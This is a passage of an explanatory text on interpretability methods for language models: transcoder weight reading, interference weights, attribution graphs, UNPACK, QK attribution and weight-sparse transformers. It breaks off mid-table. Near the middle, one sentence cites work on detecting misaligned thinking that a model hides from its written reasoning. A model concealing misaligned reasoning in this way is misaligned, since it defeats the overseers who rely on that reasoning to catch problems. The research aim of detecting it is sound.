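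Multiplying an encoder vector by the embedding matrix shows which tokens activate the feature. For one first-layer feature in GPT-2 small, the top tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", mostly endings of Polish surnames. Dunefsky and colleagues also studied the later-year task on which Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC, with prompts such as "The war lasted from 1737 to 17". They traced the fixed weights from first-layer features through head 9.1 to features in MLP layer 10. The strongest connections came from features whose top tokens included two-digit numbers, although only 100 of the model's 50,000 tokens are two-digit numbers.

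They then tried to work out what some features do without seeing any text that activates them. For feature 355 in layer 8, they traced which features contributed to it on a prompt whose text was hidden from them, and interpreted those features from their weights. The current token activated features for semicolons, and earlier tokens activated features for an opening bracket, a surname and a year. They guessed that feature 355 fires on semicolons in academic citations, and the texts that activated it most, such as "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)", confirmed this. The method did not use weights alone, because finding the contributions required running the model.

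A transcoder only approximates the original layer, and its errors may hide some of what the layer does. In a blind comparison, the researchers could interpret 41 of 50 transcoder features and 38 of 50 sparse autoencoder features, so the transcoder's simpler connections did not seem to make its features harder to interpret. But Ye and colleagues found that most transcoder features have no close counterpart among the original neurons. Such a feature may combine many neurons, or it may be an artifact of the transcoder.

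### Describing features automatically

Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Insights*, automate the reading of transcoder weights with a method called WeightLens. It works from the first layer to the last, and treats each feature as follows:

1. Multiply the encoder vector by the embedding matrix and keep the tokens with unusually high scores, at least 4 or 4.5 standard deviations from the average. The decoder vector and the unembedding matrix give an optional list of promoted tokens in the same way.
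2. Find earlier features with unusually strong connections to this one, and add the tokens that describe them.
3. Run the model on each candidate input token by itself, and keep only the tokens that activate the feature.

The second and third steps matter for a feature in layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B that activates on "all". Using the embedding matrix alone gives "Penh", "Gaulle" and "Permanente", none of which activates the feature. But a layer-18 feature whose top tokens are "All", "all" and "ALL" is very strongly connected to it.

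The check can also reject a real connection. A feature in layer 3 activates on the word "receptor" and in Python code that draws graphs. A feature for "plots" and "plotted" connects strongly to it, but neither word activates it without the surrounding code. WeightLens therefore describes the layer 3 feature only as a feature for "receptor".

The share of features that passed the check with at least one token was 58.8% in GPT-2 small, 32.7% in Gemma-2-2B and 25.4% in Llama-3.2-1B. The rate was lowest in the middle layers of Gemma and Llama, where many features depend on context. Activation-based descriptions also scored worse for the features that failed, so these features may be hard to describe by any method.

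A companion method, CircuitLens, runs the model to account for context. It finds which earlier tokens contributed to a feature's activation through attention heads, hides the other tokens, and groups the texts by which components contributed. A language model describes each group and combines the descriptions. The method also traces which output words the feature promoted. One layer-21 feature activates on words such as "on", but mainly helps produce phrases such as "the basis of".

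Golimblevskaia and colleagues scored the descriptions with the help of a language model. Clarity measures whether texts written from the description activate the feature. Responsiveness measures whether real texts that match the description activate it more than others, and purity measures whether other texts leave it inactive. The table gives averages over ten layers of Gemma-2-2B, and the baseline is a method that describes a feature from the texts that activate it most:

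| Method | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|
| WeightLens | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| Baseline for WeightLens | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| CircuitLens, 24 million tokens of text | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.45 |
| The same, with WeightLens tokens added | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| CircuitLens, 2.3 billion tokens of text | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.64 |
| Baseline for CircuitLens, 2.3 billion tokens | 0.43 | 0.70 | 0.62 |

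The baseline scored differently in the two comparisons, so each method should be judged only against the baseline score from its own comparison. WeightLens gave clearer descriptions than the baseline but missed more of what activates the features, as with the graph-drawing code. Adding WeightLens's tokens to CircuitLens made up for some of the missing text. Another test measured whether changing a feature's activation changed the output in the way its description implied. Every method averaged about 0.04 out of 1, so there is much better evidence for what activates these features than for how they affect the output.

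### Interference

WeightLens has to check its candidates because many strong connections between features are meaningless. Superposition makes such connections hard to avoid, because the features' directions overlap and each overlap produces a virtual weight.

For example, suppose the unembedding row for "benzene" is (1, 0). A chemistry feature writes (1, 0) and a feature for Hebrew text writes (1.4, 7.9). The two features' directions are 80 degrees apart, which is nearly perpendicular. Their virtual weights to "benzene" are

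$$(1, 0)\cdot(1, 0) = 1, \qquad (1.4, 7.9)\cdot(1, 0) = 1.4$$

The Hebrew feature has the larger weight because it writes a longer vector. Its connection to "benzene" is real but has almost no effect on the model's predictions, because other components give "benzene" a very low score in Hebrew text. If the probability of "benzene" would otherwise be one in a million, adding 1.4 to its logit raises that to about four in a million. Ranking connections by size would therefore wrongly suggest that Hebrew text makes the model predict "benzene". Rotating the Hebrew direction could remove the connection, but because many features share the space, this would create an overlap with some other feature.

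Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, studied such connections in tiny networks that squeeze many features through a few dimensions. In the simplest one, 100 features pass through 20 dimensions and the network tries to reproduce each feature at the output:

$$x' = \text{ReLU}(W^{\top} W x + b)$$

The virtual weights are the entries of $W^{\top}W$. Without superposition, each feature would connect only to itself, so the connections between different features are interference. When the researchers trained a second network from a different random start, each feature's connection to itself was clearly positive in both, but the interference weights were unrelated between the two networks.

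In the simple network, real weights are mostly larger than interference weights, so a size threshold would nearly separate them. The researchers therefore built a harder example, in which 128 features pass through 16 dimensions and a feature can connect to others besides itself. The two kinds of weight overlap in size in this network, as they seem to in real language models.

They consider two definitions of interference. In the first, interference is the difference between a virtual weight and the weight it would have in an ideal model with enough dimensions to avoid superposition. The second is based on how the loss changes when a single virtual weight is removed. The weight is real if removing it makes the loss noticeably worse, and interference otherwise. The definitions can disagree because the first can split a single weight into a real part and an interfering part.

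Both definitions take too much compute to apply to every weight in a large model, since ten million features would give up to 100 trillion pairs to test. The researchers compared the second definition with four measures that need less compute: the size of the weight, its average contribution on data, a version of that average that counts contributions to strongly active targets more, and how often the connection is in use. These measures were more promising for finding the weights that matter most to the loss than for finding every real weight.

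Testing weights one at a time also ignores how they interact. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) learns a ranking of all the virtual weights and tests it by keeping the top ones and setting the rest to zero. On the harder toy network, this removed interference and so gave a lower loss than the full set of weights.

### Interference in a trained language model

Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, looked for the same effect in a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. They replaced its MLP layer with a transcoder, keeping the transcoder's error as a separate correction, and wrote out every virtual weight between tokens, positions, features and output scores. This gave 331 million virtual weights, over 100 times the model's parameter count.

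They measured each weight in two ways. Helpfulness is the average rise in the loss when the weight is removed, so a harmful weight has a negative score. Effectiveness estimates how much the weight changes the model's predictions, whether for better or worse. For a virtual weight $w$ that leads to an output token, it is

$$\tfrac12\, w^2\; \mathbb{E}\big[s^2\, p\,(1-p)\big]$$

where $s$ is the activation of the source, $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the token, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over real text. When its source is active with $s = 1$, the Hebrew weight in the example scores $\tfrac12 \times 1.4^2 \times 0.000004$, or about 0.000004. If "benzene" has a probability of 0.2 in a chemistry text, the chemistry weight scores 0.08, about 20,000 times as much, although the weight itself is smaller.

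The trained model had a similar case. To complete the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", it has to predict "E" after "IN". The largest virtual weight from "IN" directly to the output favours "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. This weight is about a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from "IN", and removing it slightly improves the loss. Sorting the weights by effectiveness instead of size moved "E" up to second place, behind "T".

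Large weights can be informative. For example, the largest weights from a feature for Chinese text led to pieces of Chinese characters. But a large weight can also mislead when another path cancels it. The largest positive weights into a feature for line breaks came from positions in the text, while the same positions contributed almost the opposite amount through attention. The two contributions added up to a roughly constant amount, so they could not determine when the feature activated.

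Across the whole model, nearly all of the most effective weights were helpful, and the best of them were at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. Among moderately effective weights, helpful and harmful ones were mixed. Removing the least effective 70% of weights raised the loss, initially 3.38, by only about 0.01, and removing the least effective 85% raised it by 0.07. Removing the smallest weights instead raised the loss much more.

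That still leaves far too many weights to read. In a random sample, 47.6% of the weights were helpful on average, which would mean over 150 million in this tiny model. About 2.4% of all weights account for 90% of the total helpfulness, but that is still eight million weights, nearly three times the model's original parameter count, and the estimate ignores interactions between them. Turner and colleagues suspect that a better way of scoring weights won't solve this, and that researchers need a different set of features in which fewer connections matter.

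Separating real connections from interference takes a lot of data. The researchers estimated the helpfulness of 7,765 sampled weights using a billion tokens of text, about ten times as much as they had used to train the model. Measures that take less computation also need data. One, TWERA, gives more weight to connections between features that are often active together. Golimblevskaia and colleagues point out that its results can differ greatly from the raw weights and depend on the text used to calculate it.

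Weight analysis can therefore list every connection a model could use, but identifying the ones it does use requires some information about the inputs. The formula for effectiveness, for example, multiplies a factor from the weights by one from real text. The amount of information needed depends on the question. WeightLens runs the model only on single tokens, but it can confirm only features that respond to them.

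Filtering by data also partly defeats the purpose of reading weights, which is to learn how a model would behave on untried inputs. A connection that is harmless on ordinary text may matter on unusual text. Olah and colleagues mention the hypothesis that interference helps cause adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model fail. They think alignment research can probably ignore interference weights, but they are not fully convinced. Two ways to reduce the problem are training models with few non-zero weights and building attribution graphs, which trace connections between features on one prompt at a time.

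## Tracing contributions backward from the output to the input

DLA gives no credit to heads that only prepare information for later components, such as the duplicate token heads in the IOI circuit. To credit them, we have to trace further back. Once we know that a name mover wrote towards "Mary", we can ask which earlier components supplied what it read, then what those components read, and so on back to the input tokens.

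### Freezing the non-linear parts

Each step back divides a component's contribution among its inputs. This is simple for a linear component. If $y = Mx$ and $x = c_1 + c_2$, then $c_1$ supplies $Mc_1$ and $c_2$ supplies $Mc_2$. Non-linear steps don't divide this way, so researchers freeze the attention weights, the normalisation scales and each neuron's gate (the ratio of its activation to its input) at their values from one forward pass.

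On that one prompt, each attention or MLP layer then adds $M_l x$ to the stream, where $x$ holds the vectors at all positions and $M_l$ is a fixed matrix. Leaving out biases, two layers give

$$x^{\text{final}} = (I + M_2)(I + M_1)\,x^0 = x^0 + M_1 x^0 + M_2 x^0 + M_2 M_1 x^0$$

with one term for each route from input to output. GPT-2 small has 24 attention and MLP layers, so it has $2^{24}$, or about 17 million, such routes even before we separate the heads. But we don't need to list them. If $u$ is the output direction, the vector $(I + M_2)^{\top}u$ shows how much anything in the stream before layer 2 adds to the score, over all later routes together. Multiplying by $(I + M_1)^{\top}$ gives the same for the input.

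These sums are exact for the recorded run, but they can be wrong for other runs. The neuron $\text{ReLU}(a + b - 1)$, with $a = b = 1$, is again an example. With the gate frozen open, $a$ and $b$ each contribute 1 and the bias contributes −1. Removing either input lowers the activation by 1, which matches its contribution. But removing both also lowers it by only 1, although their contributions add up to 2.

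Like DLA, a calculation with frozen attention also gives an S-inhibition head no credit for raising a name mover's attention to "Mary".

### Information flow routes

Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*, trace a prediction back by asking, at each step, which vectors make up most of a sum. If $y = z_1 + \dots + z_m$, the share of $z_j$ is

$$\frac{p_j}{\sum_k p_k}, \qquad p_j = \max\big(\lVert y\rVert_1 - \lVert z_j - y\rVert_1,\; 0\big)$$

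where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ adds up the absolute values of a vector's entries. A vector gets a large share if it is close to the whole sum. The search for routes then has three steps:

1. Start with the final vector at the last position, and calculate the share of each vector that adds up to it.
2. Keep the connections whose share is above a threshold $\tau$, such as 0.04.
3. Repeat this for every vector that the remaining connections lead to, until only token embeddings are left.

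At an attention layer, each pair of a head and a source position contributes its own vector, $A_{ij} W_{OV} x_j$, with the attention weight and the normalisation held fixed. The method treats an MLP layer's output as a single vector, so it does not identify which part of the residual stream the layer used.

The shares have no sign and do not depend on the output token. For example, suppose three heads write in two dimensions, one for "Mary" and one for "John":

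| Output | Share of the sum (4, 2) | Contribution to "Mary" minus "John" |
|---|---|---|
| (5, 0) | 60% | +5 |
| (0, 2) | 40% | −2 |
| (−1, 0) | 0% | −1 |

The second and third heads both work against "Mary", but the second gets 40% and the third gets 0%. A large share therefore shows that a head shaped the final vector, but not whether it helped the answer. The shares also depend on the choice of axes. Vectors (2, 0) and (0, 1) get 67% and 33% of their sum, but if we rotate both by 45 degrees, they get 100% and 0%. Yet Elhage and colleagues' argument about rotating the stream implies that a suitably rotated model would behave identically.

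The threshold applies to each step separately. Suppose a head supplies 5% of a vector, and that vector supplies 5% of the next. Both steps pass a 4% threshold, although ALTI-Logit, which multiplies the shares, would give the head only 0.25%.

On IOI prompts, the routes in GPT-2 small consisted largely of heads from the known circuit, along with several others that appeared on nearly every prompt. When Ferrando and Voita subtracted how often each head appeared on ABC prompts from how often it appeared on IOI prompts, these general-purpose heads dropped out, as did the previous-token heads, which the model uses on both kinds of prompt. The method can find routes from a single prompt, but isolating the heads specific to a task still required comparison with other prompts.

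The choice of that second prompt also mattered on the later-year task. Earlier patching work had used corrupted prompts in which the first year ended in 01. The routes hardly changed on these prompts, perhaps because the model still has to avoid 00. When the first year ended in 00, the heads that compare years became less important. Ferrando and Voita take this as evidence that patching results are fragile, since they depend on a person's choice of template.

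The search took 5 seconds for 50 IOI examples, compared with 8 minutes for ACDC. This makes it practical to look for patterns across ordinary text instead of a single task. In Llama 2 7B, previous-token heads were nearly always among the most important in their layers. Some of the most important heads for addition were among the least important on web text, so an average over general text can miss heads that matter a lot for one skill.

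*The Same But Different* (2024) compared multilingual models using both information flow routes and path patching. It found that information flow routes tend to give larger circuits than path patching, with more general-purpose components. This is consistent with the method's purpose, which is to find everything that shaped the final vector.

### UNPACK: passing back signed credit

Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *Every Component Is a Lookup*, keep the sign and also pass credit to the components that determined where a head attended. Their method, UNPACK, treats attention heads and MLP layers as two cases of one formula, $\phi(S)\,U$. The scores $S$ go through a function $\phi$ to become weights, and the component writes the weighted sum of the vectors in $U$:

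| | Attention head | MLP layer |
|---|---|---|
| One entry $i$ | A source position | A neuron |
| Score $S_i$ | Match between query and key | Input to the neuron |
| Function $\phi$ | Softmax | Activation function |
| Vector $U_i$ | What the head reads there | The neuron's output vector |

Each component starts with its DLA as credit, $I$. UNPACK first divides this among the component's entries:

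$$I_i = I\;\frac{\phi(S)_i\,\langle U_i, d\rangle}{\sum_k \phi(S)_k\,\langle U_k, d\rangle}$$

At the output, $d$ is the direction of the target token, and further back it is the direction that the component wrote. In the toy model, Head A has a credit of 1.00 and receives amounts of 4 from "Mary" and −1 from "John". Dividing each amount by their sum, 3, gives credits of 1.33 and −0.33, the same split that DLA gave.

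UNPACK then identifies the earlier components that contributed to each entry. For a neuron, these are the components that contributed to its input. For an attention head, UNPACK splits the credit of each source position equally among a value, a key and a query branch, which trace V-, K- and Q-composition back to earlier components.

An equal three-way split sends 0.44 of the 1.33 for "Mary" back through the query, where an S-inhibition head can receive some of it. The process repeats until all the credit reaches the token embeddings. However, the equal split isn't based on anything in the model, so the query branch gets a third even if the head would attend to "Mary" whatever its query.

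Dividing by a sum is risky when its terms nearly cancel. If two components contribute 10 and −9, their sum is 1, and a credit of 1 becomes credits of 10 and −9. After a few such steps, these credits would be far larger than all the others. UNPACK therefore sets a minimum for the denominator's absolute value. With a minimum of 5, the credits would be 2 and −1.8, but they would add up to 0.2 instead of 1, so some credit would be lost.

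Chen and colleagues tested the floor by replacing input tokens in order of their credit and tracking the probability of the model's answer. On 15 short texts, the credits passed this test every time with floor settings from 0.2 to 2.0. Without a floor, they passed 53% of the time, which is about chance.

The method can also start from a head inside the model instead of the output. On 100 IOI prompts in GPT-2 small, the researchers started from heads in the known circuit and ranked the earlier heads by the credit they received. They left out layer 0, whose heads otherwise crowd the top:

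| Starting heads | Branch | Expected earlier heads | Found | Median rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name movers | Query | S-inhibition | 100% | 1 |
| Name movers | Key | S-inhibition | 48% | 10 |
| S-inhibition | Value | Duplicate token | 95% | 1 |
| S-inhibition | Value | Induction | 96% | 2 |
| Induction | Key | Previous token | 98% | 3 |

UNPACK recovered the connections that Wang and colleagues had found by path patching, including the correct branch. But these connections would have been harder to find without already knowing the branch. With all three branches combined, heads 1.4, 1.8 and 1.1 each sent more credit to the name movers than S-inhibition head 8.6 did, and several layer-0 heads sent far more.

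ABC prompts, in which no name repeats, helped separate the two groups. Duplicate token head 3.0 supplied 4.4% of the credit reaching the S-inhibition heads on IOI prompts but only 0.2% on ABC prompts, while head 0.1's share rose from 10.8% to 14.7%. Chen and colleagues compare such layer-0 heads to a bias term because these heads contribute a similar amount whatever the task. Like the information flow routes, UNPACK's credits are a much better guide to the task's circuit when they are compared with those from a second prompt.

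Adding up the credit that reaches each token shows which words contributed most to the answer. An earlier version of the paper reports that the correct name ranked first on 97 of 100 IOI prompts in GPT-2 small, compared with 21 when credit could pass only through keys. That alone is weak evidence that the method found the circuit, because the name would also receive a lot of credit in a model that just copied it. A better test compares the two mentions of "John" when UNPACK traces the score of "John" against that of "Mary". In Pythia-6.9B, the first mention received 33.9% of the total positive credit, while the second, where the model detects the repetition, received −29.3%. When the name at that position was not a repeat, it received 14.7% towards its own score. The first mention also received more credit than the second in the four smaller Pythia models, though only narrowly in Pythia-2.8B.

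The researchers also compared the strength of individual connections with the effect of ablation in the five Pythia models (160 million to 6.9 billion parameters). They subtracted a component's output from the input of every later attention layer, or of every later MLP layer, and measured how much prediction got worse. Among components in the same layer, the rank correlation between connection strength and the drop in prediction quality was 0.72 to 0.86 for attention and 0.86 to 0.96 for MLP layers. These strengths are calculated directly from how much one component changes another's scores, before any credit passes backward, so the correlations support the individual links but provide little evidence about the rules for combining them into long routes.

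### Attribution graphs

UNPACK's smallest units are heads and neurons, and many neurons are polysemantic. Anthropic's attribution graphs use learned features instead. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, replace the MLP layers with a cross-layer transcoder. Its features each read the stream at one layer, as in an ordinary transcoder, but can write to the output of that MLP layer and every later one. If $a^{\ell'}$ holds the activations of the features that read at layer $\ell'$, the substitute for the output of MLP layer $\ell$ is

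$$\hat y^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

A model often strengthens the same information over several layers, and a single cross-layer feature can represent the whole chain. On a prompt about capital cities, the average route from input to output had 2.3 steps with cross-layer features and 3.7 when each layer had its own transcoder. The shorter routes are easier to read but match the original model's computation less closely. In the per-layer graph for this prompt, features for Copenhagen and Denmark strengthened each other in turn, which the cross-layer graph did not show.

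The researchers trained transcoders with up to 10 million features for an 18-layer model and up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the largest transcoder for the 18-layer model replaced its MLP layers, the top token matched the original model's on about 50% of test prompts. The researchers left out prompts that the original model got wrong and those where it was at least 80% confident, so the rate on ordinary text could be quite different.

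A model that agrees with the original half the time can't reliably explain a particular answer. For each prompt, the researchers therefore add the transcoder's error back at every layer and position, and freeze the attention weights and normalisation scales. The corrected model then gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, though it may compute that output in a different way.

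The graph has nodes for the input tokens, active features, errors and likely output tokens. An edge is the amount that one node directly contributes to another's input. For a source feature $s$ and a later feature $t$, it is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} e_t^{\top} J_{\ell}\, d_s^{\ell}$$

Here $a_s$ is the source's activation, $d_s^{\ell}$ is the vector it writes at layer $\ell$, and $e_t$ is the vector the target uses to read the stream. The matrix $J_\ell$ carries information from the source's position to the target's along every path that goes through residual connections and frozen attention heads but not through another MLP layer. If the source's activation is 4 and the rest of the formula comes to 0.5, the edge is 2. The edges into a feature add up to its input, as contributions in DLA add up to the logit.

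One graph shows how the 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each activate features that promote that word's first letter in the right place, and these activate features that promote "DAG" as a whole.

Error nodes have no incoming edges, because the graph has no explanation for what the transcoder failed to reproduce, so a path traced backward ends when it reaches one. For a sample text, 61% of the influence on the output traced back to input tokens in the cross-layer graph, compared with 37% in a graph built from ordinary transcoders, and the rest traced back to error nodes in both graphs.

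Even a short prompt can give millions of edges, so the researchers prune the graph. They replace every edge with its absolute value and scale the edges into each node so that they add up to one. If $A$ is the resulting matrix, the influence of each node on every other, over routes of any length, is

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

They then remove the nodes and edges with the least influence on the output. With the default settings, this pruning removes about 90% of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%. Pruned graphs can still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, so people group similar features by hand. Because taking absolute values removes the signs, two strong routes that cancel each other can both remain after pruning.

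Ameisen and colleagues tested the graphs by changing features in the original model. For "36+59=", one path in Claude 3.5 Haiku works out the last digit while others estimate the size of the sum. When the researchers reversed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95. Only the last digit changed, as expected from the graph. A last digit of 8 would fit 9 + 9, but they warn against reading much into this, because reversing the features for 9 gave 91, while 6 + 6 would give a last digit of 2.

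The influence of one feature on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with how much the second changed when the first was ablated. Changes to the corrected model and the original had similar effects one layer later, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew over further layers. The graphs are therefore more trustworthy for short steps than for long chains. In the experiments on individual prompts, the researchers held the attention weights at their original values, so they could not detect effects that come from changing where heads attend.

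### Why a head attended where it did

An attribution graph shows what information moved between positions but not why it moved. When Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally", the graph has a strong edge from the first "Sally" to the output, but it doesn't show why the model attended to "Sally" rather than some other word.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, fill this gap with QK attribution. A sparse autoencoder can approximate the vectors at the query and key positions as sums of features, with activations $a_m$ and $b_n$ and directions $v_m$ and $v_n$. Multiplying out the raw attention score gives

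$$x_q^{\top} W_{QK}\, x_k = \sum_m \sum_n a_m b_n\,\big(v_m^{\top} W_{QK}\, v_n\big) + \text{terms with biases and errors}$$

Each term in the double sum is the amount that one pair of features adds to the score. Franco and Crovella split attention scores in a similar way, but use singular directions of the weight matrix instead of learned features.

The researchers also need to know which heads carried an edge. Features many layers apart can interact through a huge number of chains of heads, so they use features of the residual stream at every layer and connect only neighbouring layers. Each edge between positions then passes through just one attention layer, and the share that belongs to head $h$ is

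$$a_s a_t\,\big(v_t^{\top} W_{OV}^{h}\, v_s\big)\, A^{h}_{ts}$$

where $A^{h}_{ts}$ is the attention weight from the target's position to the source's. The price is that edges through MLP layers are no longer linear, as they are with transcoders, so those edges may apply only very close to the original input.

One of their examples asks Claude 3.5 Haiku a yes-or-no question, whether the colour of a banana is yellow. The model answers "Yes", but answers "No" if "red" replaces "yellow". Tracing back from "Yes" leads to a feature for plausible properties of things, and from "No" to a feature for statements that don't fit. Both receive strong input from features at the word "banana", which differ little between the two prompts. The original kind of graph therefore would not explain why the answers differ.

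The difference was in the heads that carried the information. QK attribution showed that two groups of heads respond in opposite ways when the colour is the query and "banana" is the key:

| Heads | "Yellow" with "banana" | "Red" with "banana" |
|---|---|---|
| Concordance heads | Raises the attention score | Lowers it |
| Discordance heads | Lowers the attention score | Raises it |

If the colour fits, the concordance heads attend to "banana" and write a signal that the property is plausible. If it doesn't, the discordance heads attend to it and write a signal that the statement is wrong. The researchers had expected the model to work out a banana's colour and then compare it with the stated one, but they found no clear evidence of this.

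To test the account, they strengthened a "red" feature and weakened a "yellow" one in the queries of these heads, but left the word "yellow" in the prompt. The concordance heads attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more, and the answer changed to "No". The same heads also helped check whether 18 + 5 = 23, so they seem to test for matches in general, not just between colours.

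The method explains only raw attention scores, but a head may attend to "banana" partly because other words scored low. Kamath and colleagues can see the scores at those other positions but have to check them by hand. Changing a few heads may also not be enough to control the output. To stop the model from completing "Aunt" with "Sally", they had to change the keys of roughly 3–10% of all heads. When they froze the attention of the remaining heads, they needed to change fewer than half as many. They suspect that, without freezing, other heads compensate by starting to attend to "Sally", as in the self-repair that McGrath and colleagues found.

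Even with QK attribution, these graphs explain one prompt at a time and leave part of the computation in error nodes. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team has since moved away from its long-held aim of fully understanding models by breaking them into components and describing how these interact. The team now prioritizes work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as investigating why a model misbehaved and detecting misaligned thinking that doesn't appear in its written reasoning. The second task has become more urgent because newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. Google DeepMind's team announced a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

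## Making a model's weights easier to read

Nearly every weight in an ordinary transformer is non-zero, so each neuron connects to nearly every entry of the residual stream, and superposition spreads each feature over many of those connections. To make the weights easier to read, researchers have tried training models in which most weights are zero and rewriting an existing model's weights as a sum of simpler parts.

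### Training with few connections

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small transformers on Python code, leaving as few as one weight in a thousand nonzero. They started with dense weights and, after every update, kept only the largest entries of each matrix and set the rest to zero. They gradually reduced the number of entries kept over the first half of training. A separate dense table stored which tokens tend to follow which, so the sparse weights didn't have to.

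Sparse weights give single entries of the residual stream a meaning they lack in a dense model. We can rotate a dense model's stream freely, but rotating a sparse model's would fill its weight matrices with non-zero numbers. Training therefore favours representing a concept with one or a few entries, and the researchers could often say what an entry stood for.

In their circuits, a node is one neuron, one dimension of a head's queries, keys or values, or one entry of the stream that a layer reads or writes. An edge is one non-zero weight. They wrote 20 tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a piece of code. To find the circuit for each task, they learned a mask that keeps some nodes and freezes the others at their average activation over the training data. They searched for the smallest circuit with a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% on the right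 answer.

Circuits in the sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with the same pretraining loss. One of the simplest, with 12 nodes and 9 edges, closes a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it:

1. In the first MLP layer, one neuron detects an opening quote of either kind. Another is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one.
2. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal as its key. Its query is almost the same at every token, so it attends to the opening quote.
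3. The head uses the second neuron's signal as its value and copies it to the end of the string. A positive signal favours a double quote there, and a negative one favours a single quote.

The two neurons and the head's key and value dimensions have only 41 edges to the rest of the model, including the nine in the circuit. Gao and colleagues hope people could find such a circuit without any prompts from the task. They are less hopeful about a circuit that counts nested brackets, whose six main nodes have 283 edges.

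The bracket circuit led to a good test. One head averages a signal for open brackets over the text so far, and a later head checks whether the average is high enough to indicate a list inside a list. If each open bracket counts as 1, two brackets in 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but in 40 tokens they give only 0.05. The model should therefore mistake a long nested list for a flat one. The full model and dense models of similar ability all made this mistake. This is better evidence than the pruning score because it concerns the unpruned model on inputs that the search never used.

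Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same ability, partly because graphics chips are built for dense blocks of numbers. For a given model size, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. A larger model with the same number of non-zero weights has smaller circuits and predicts better, but the researchers have not managed to keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They don't expect anyone to train a frontier model this way.

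They also trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with learned maps that translate activations between the two. When they changed the sparse model's signal for quote type and translated the change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. A similar test on another task had a weaker effect.

### When a readable circuit is wrong

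A researcher who repeated the work in February 2026, using models trained on simple stories, also found smaller circuits in the sparse models on two of three tasks, but in only some of them on the third. The circuits looked interpretable, but several tests suggested that they did not show how the full model worked.

The researcher first made up a nonsense task, in which the model had to predict "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did this with over 95% accuracy, while the circuit for the sensible task of choosing "he" or "she" had about 10. Pruning had evidently built the larger circuit from parts that the model normally uses for something else.

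In the circuit for "he" and "she", a head that normally attends to the name attended equally to every token. The circuit still worked because it kept only value nodes that respond to names, so attention did not have to pick out the name's position. Some nodes also changed roles. For example, one was positive for men's names in the full model but negative for women's names in the pruned model.

Another task used sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the right answer is "him". During pruning, the two names always had different genders, so a circuit could succeed by choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second name's gender. The researcher ran the search 100 times, and 77 of the resulting circuits reached the target loss. On sentences where both names had the same gender, the full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81%, but many of these 77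 circuits gave it a probability near zero.

Normalisation was part of the problem. It amplifies whatever remains after pruning, so a few nodes can appear to be enough for a computation that needs many. Holding the normalisation scale at its original value led to much larger circuits.

These tests replaced pruned nodes with zeros, which gave smaller circuits, whereas Gao and colleagues used averages. The researcher concedes that averages might have given more faithful circuits, though the circuit for choosing between "he" and "she" would have needed about 100 more nodes. The criticism is of the pruning, not of sparse training, which may still produce a model that is easier to understand. If a search can find a circuit for a nonsense task, then small size and low loss are not enough to show that its circuit for a real task is right, although that circuit may still be right.

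Gao and colleagues had already said that average ablation is an imperfect test. They had checked that ablating a circuit's nodes hurt the full model's performance on the task. This shows that the full model depends on those nodes, but it could still use them differently from the pruned model.

### Explaining one weight at a time

A circuit describes what a weight does on one task. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, asked instead when a single weight matters anywhere in ordinary text. They took a sample of non-zero weights from MLP layers and tested each one in three steps:

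1. Set the weight to zero and record how much the model's prediction changes at every token.
2. Show a language model the places that account for 90% of the total change, and ask it for 100 candidate rules about when the weight matters. Each rule is a short program that looks at nearby tokens.
3. Set the weight to zero everywhere except where a rule holds, and measure how much of the lost performance returns.

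With $\text{CE}_0$ as the original loss, $\text{CE}_\varnothing$ as the loss without the weight and $\text{CE}_f$ as the loss when the weight works only where rule $f$ holds, the recovery is

$$1 - \frac{\text{CE}_f - \text{CE}_0}{\text{CE}_\varnothing - \text{CE}_0}$$

Suppose removing a weight raises the loss from 2.0000 to 2.0010, and restoring it only where the rule holds lowers the loss to 2.0001. This recovers 0.9 of the increase. The researchers also restore the weight everywhere except where the rule holds, which should recover little. If that recovers 0.2 of the increase, the rule's score is the smaller of 0.9 and 1 − 0.2, which is 0.8. To pass, a rule must score at least 0.75 and apply to no more than half of all tokens.

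The table gives the share of weights with a passing rule. The last column is the strictest, because a rule had to pass reliably across ten further samples of text:

| Model | Text used to write the rule | New text | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
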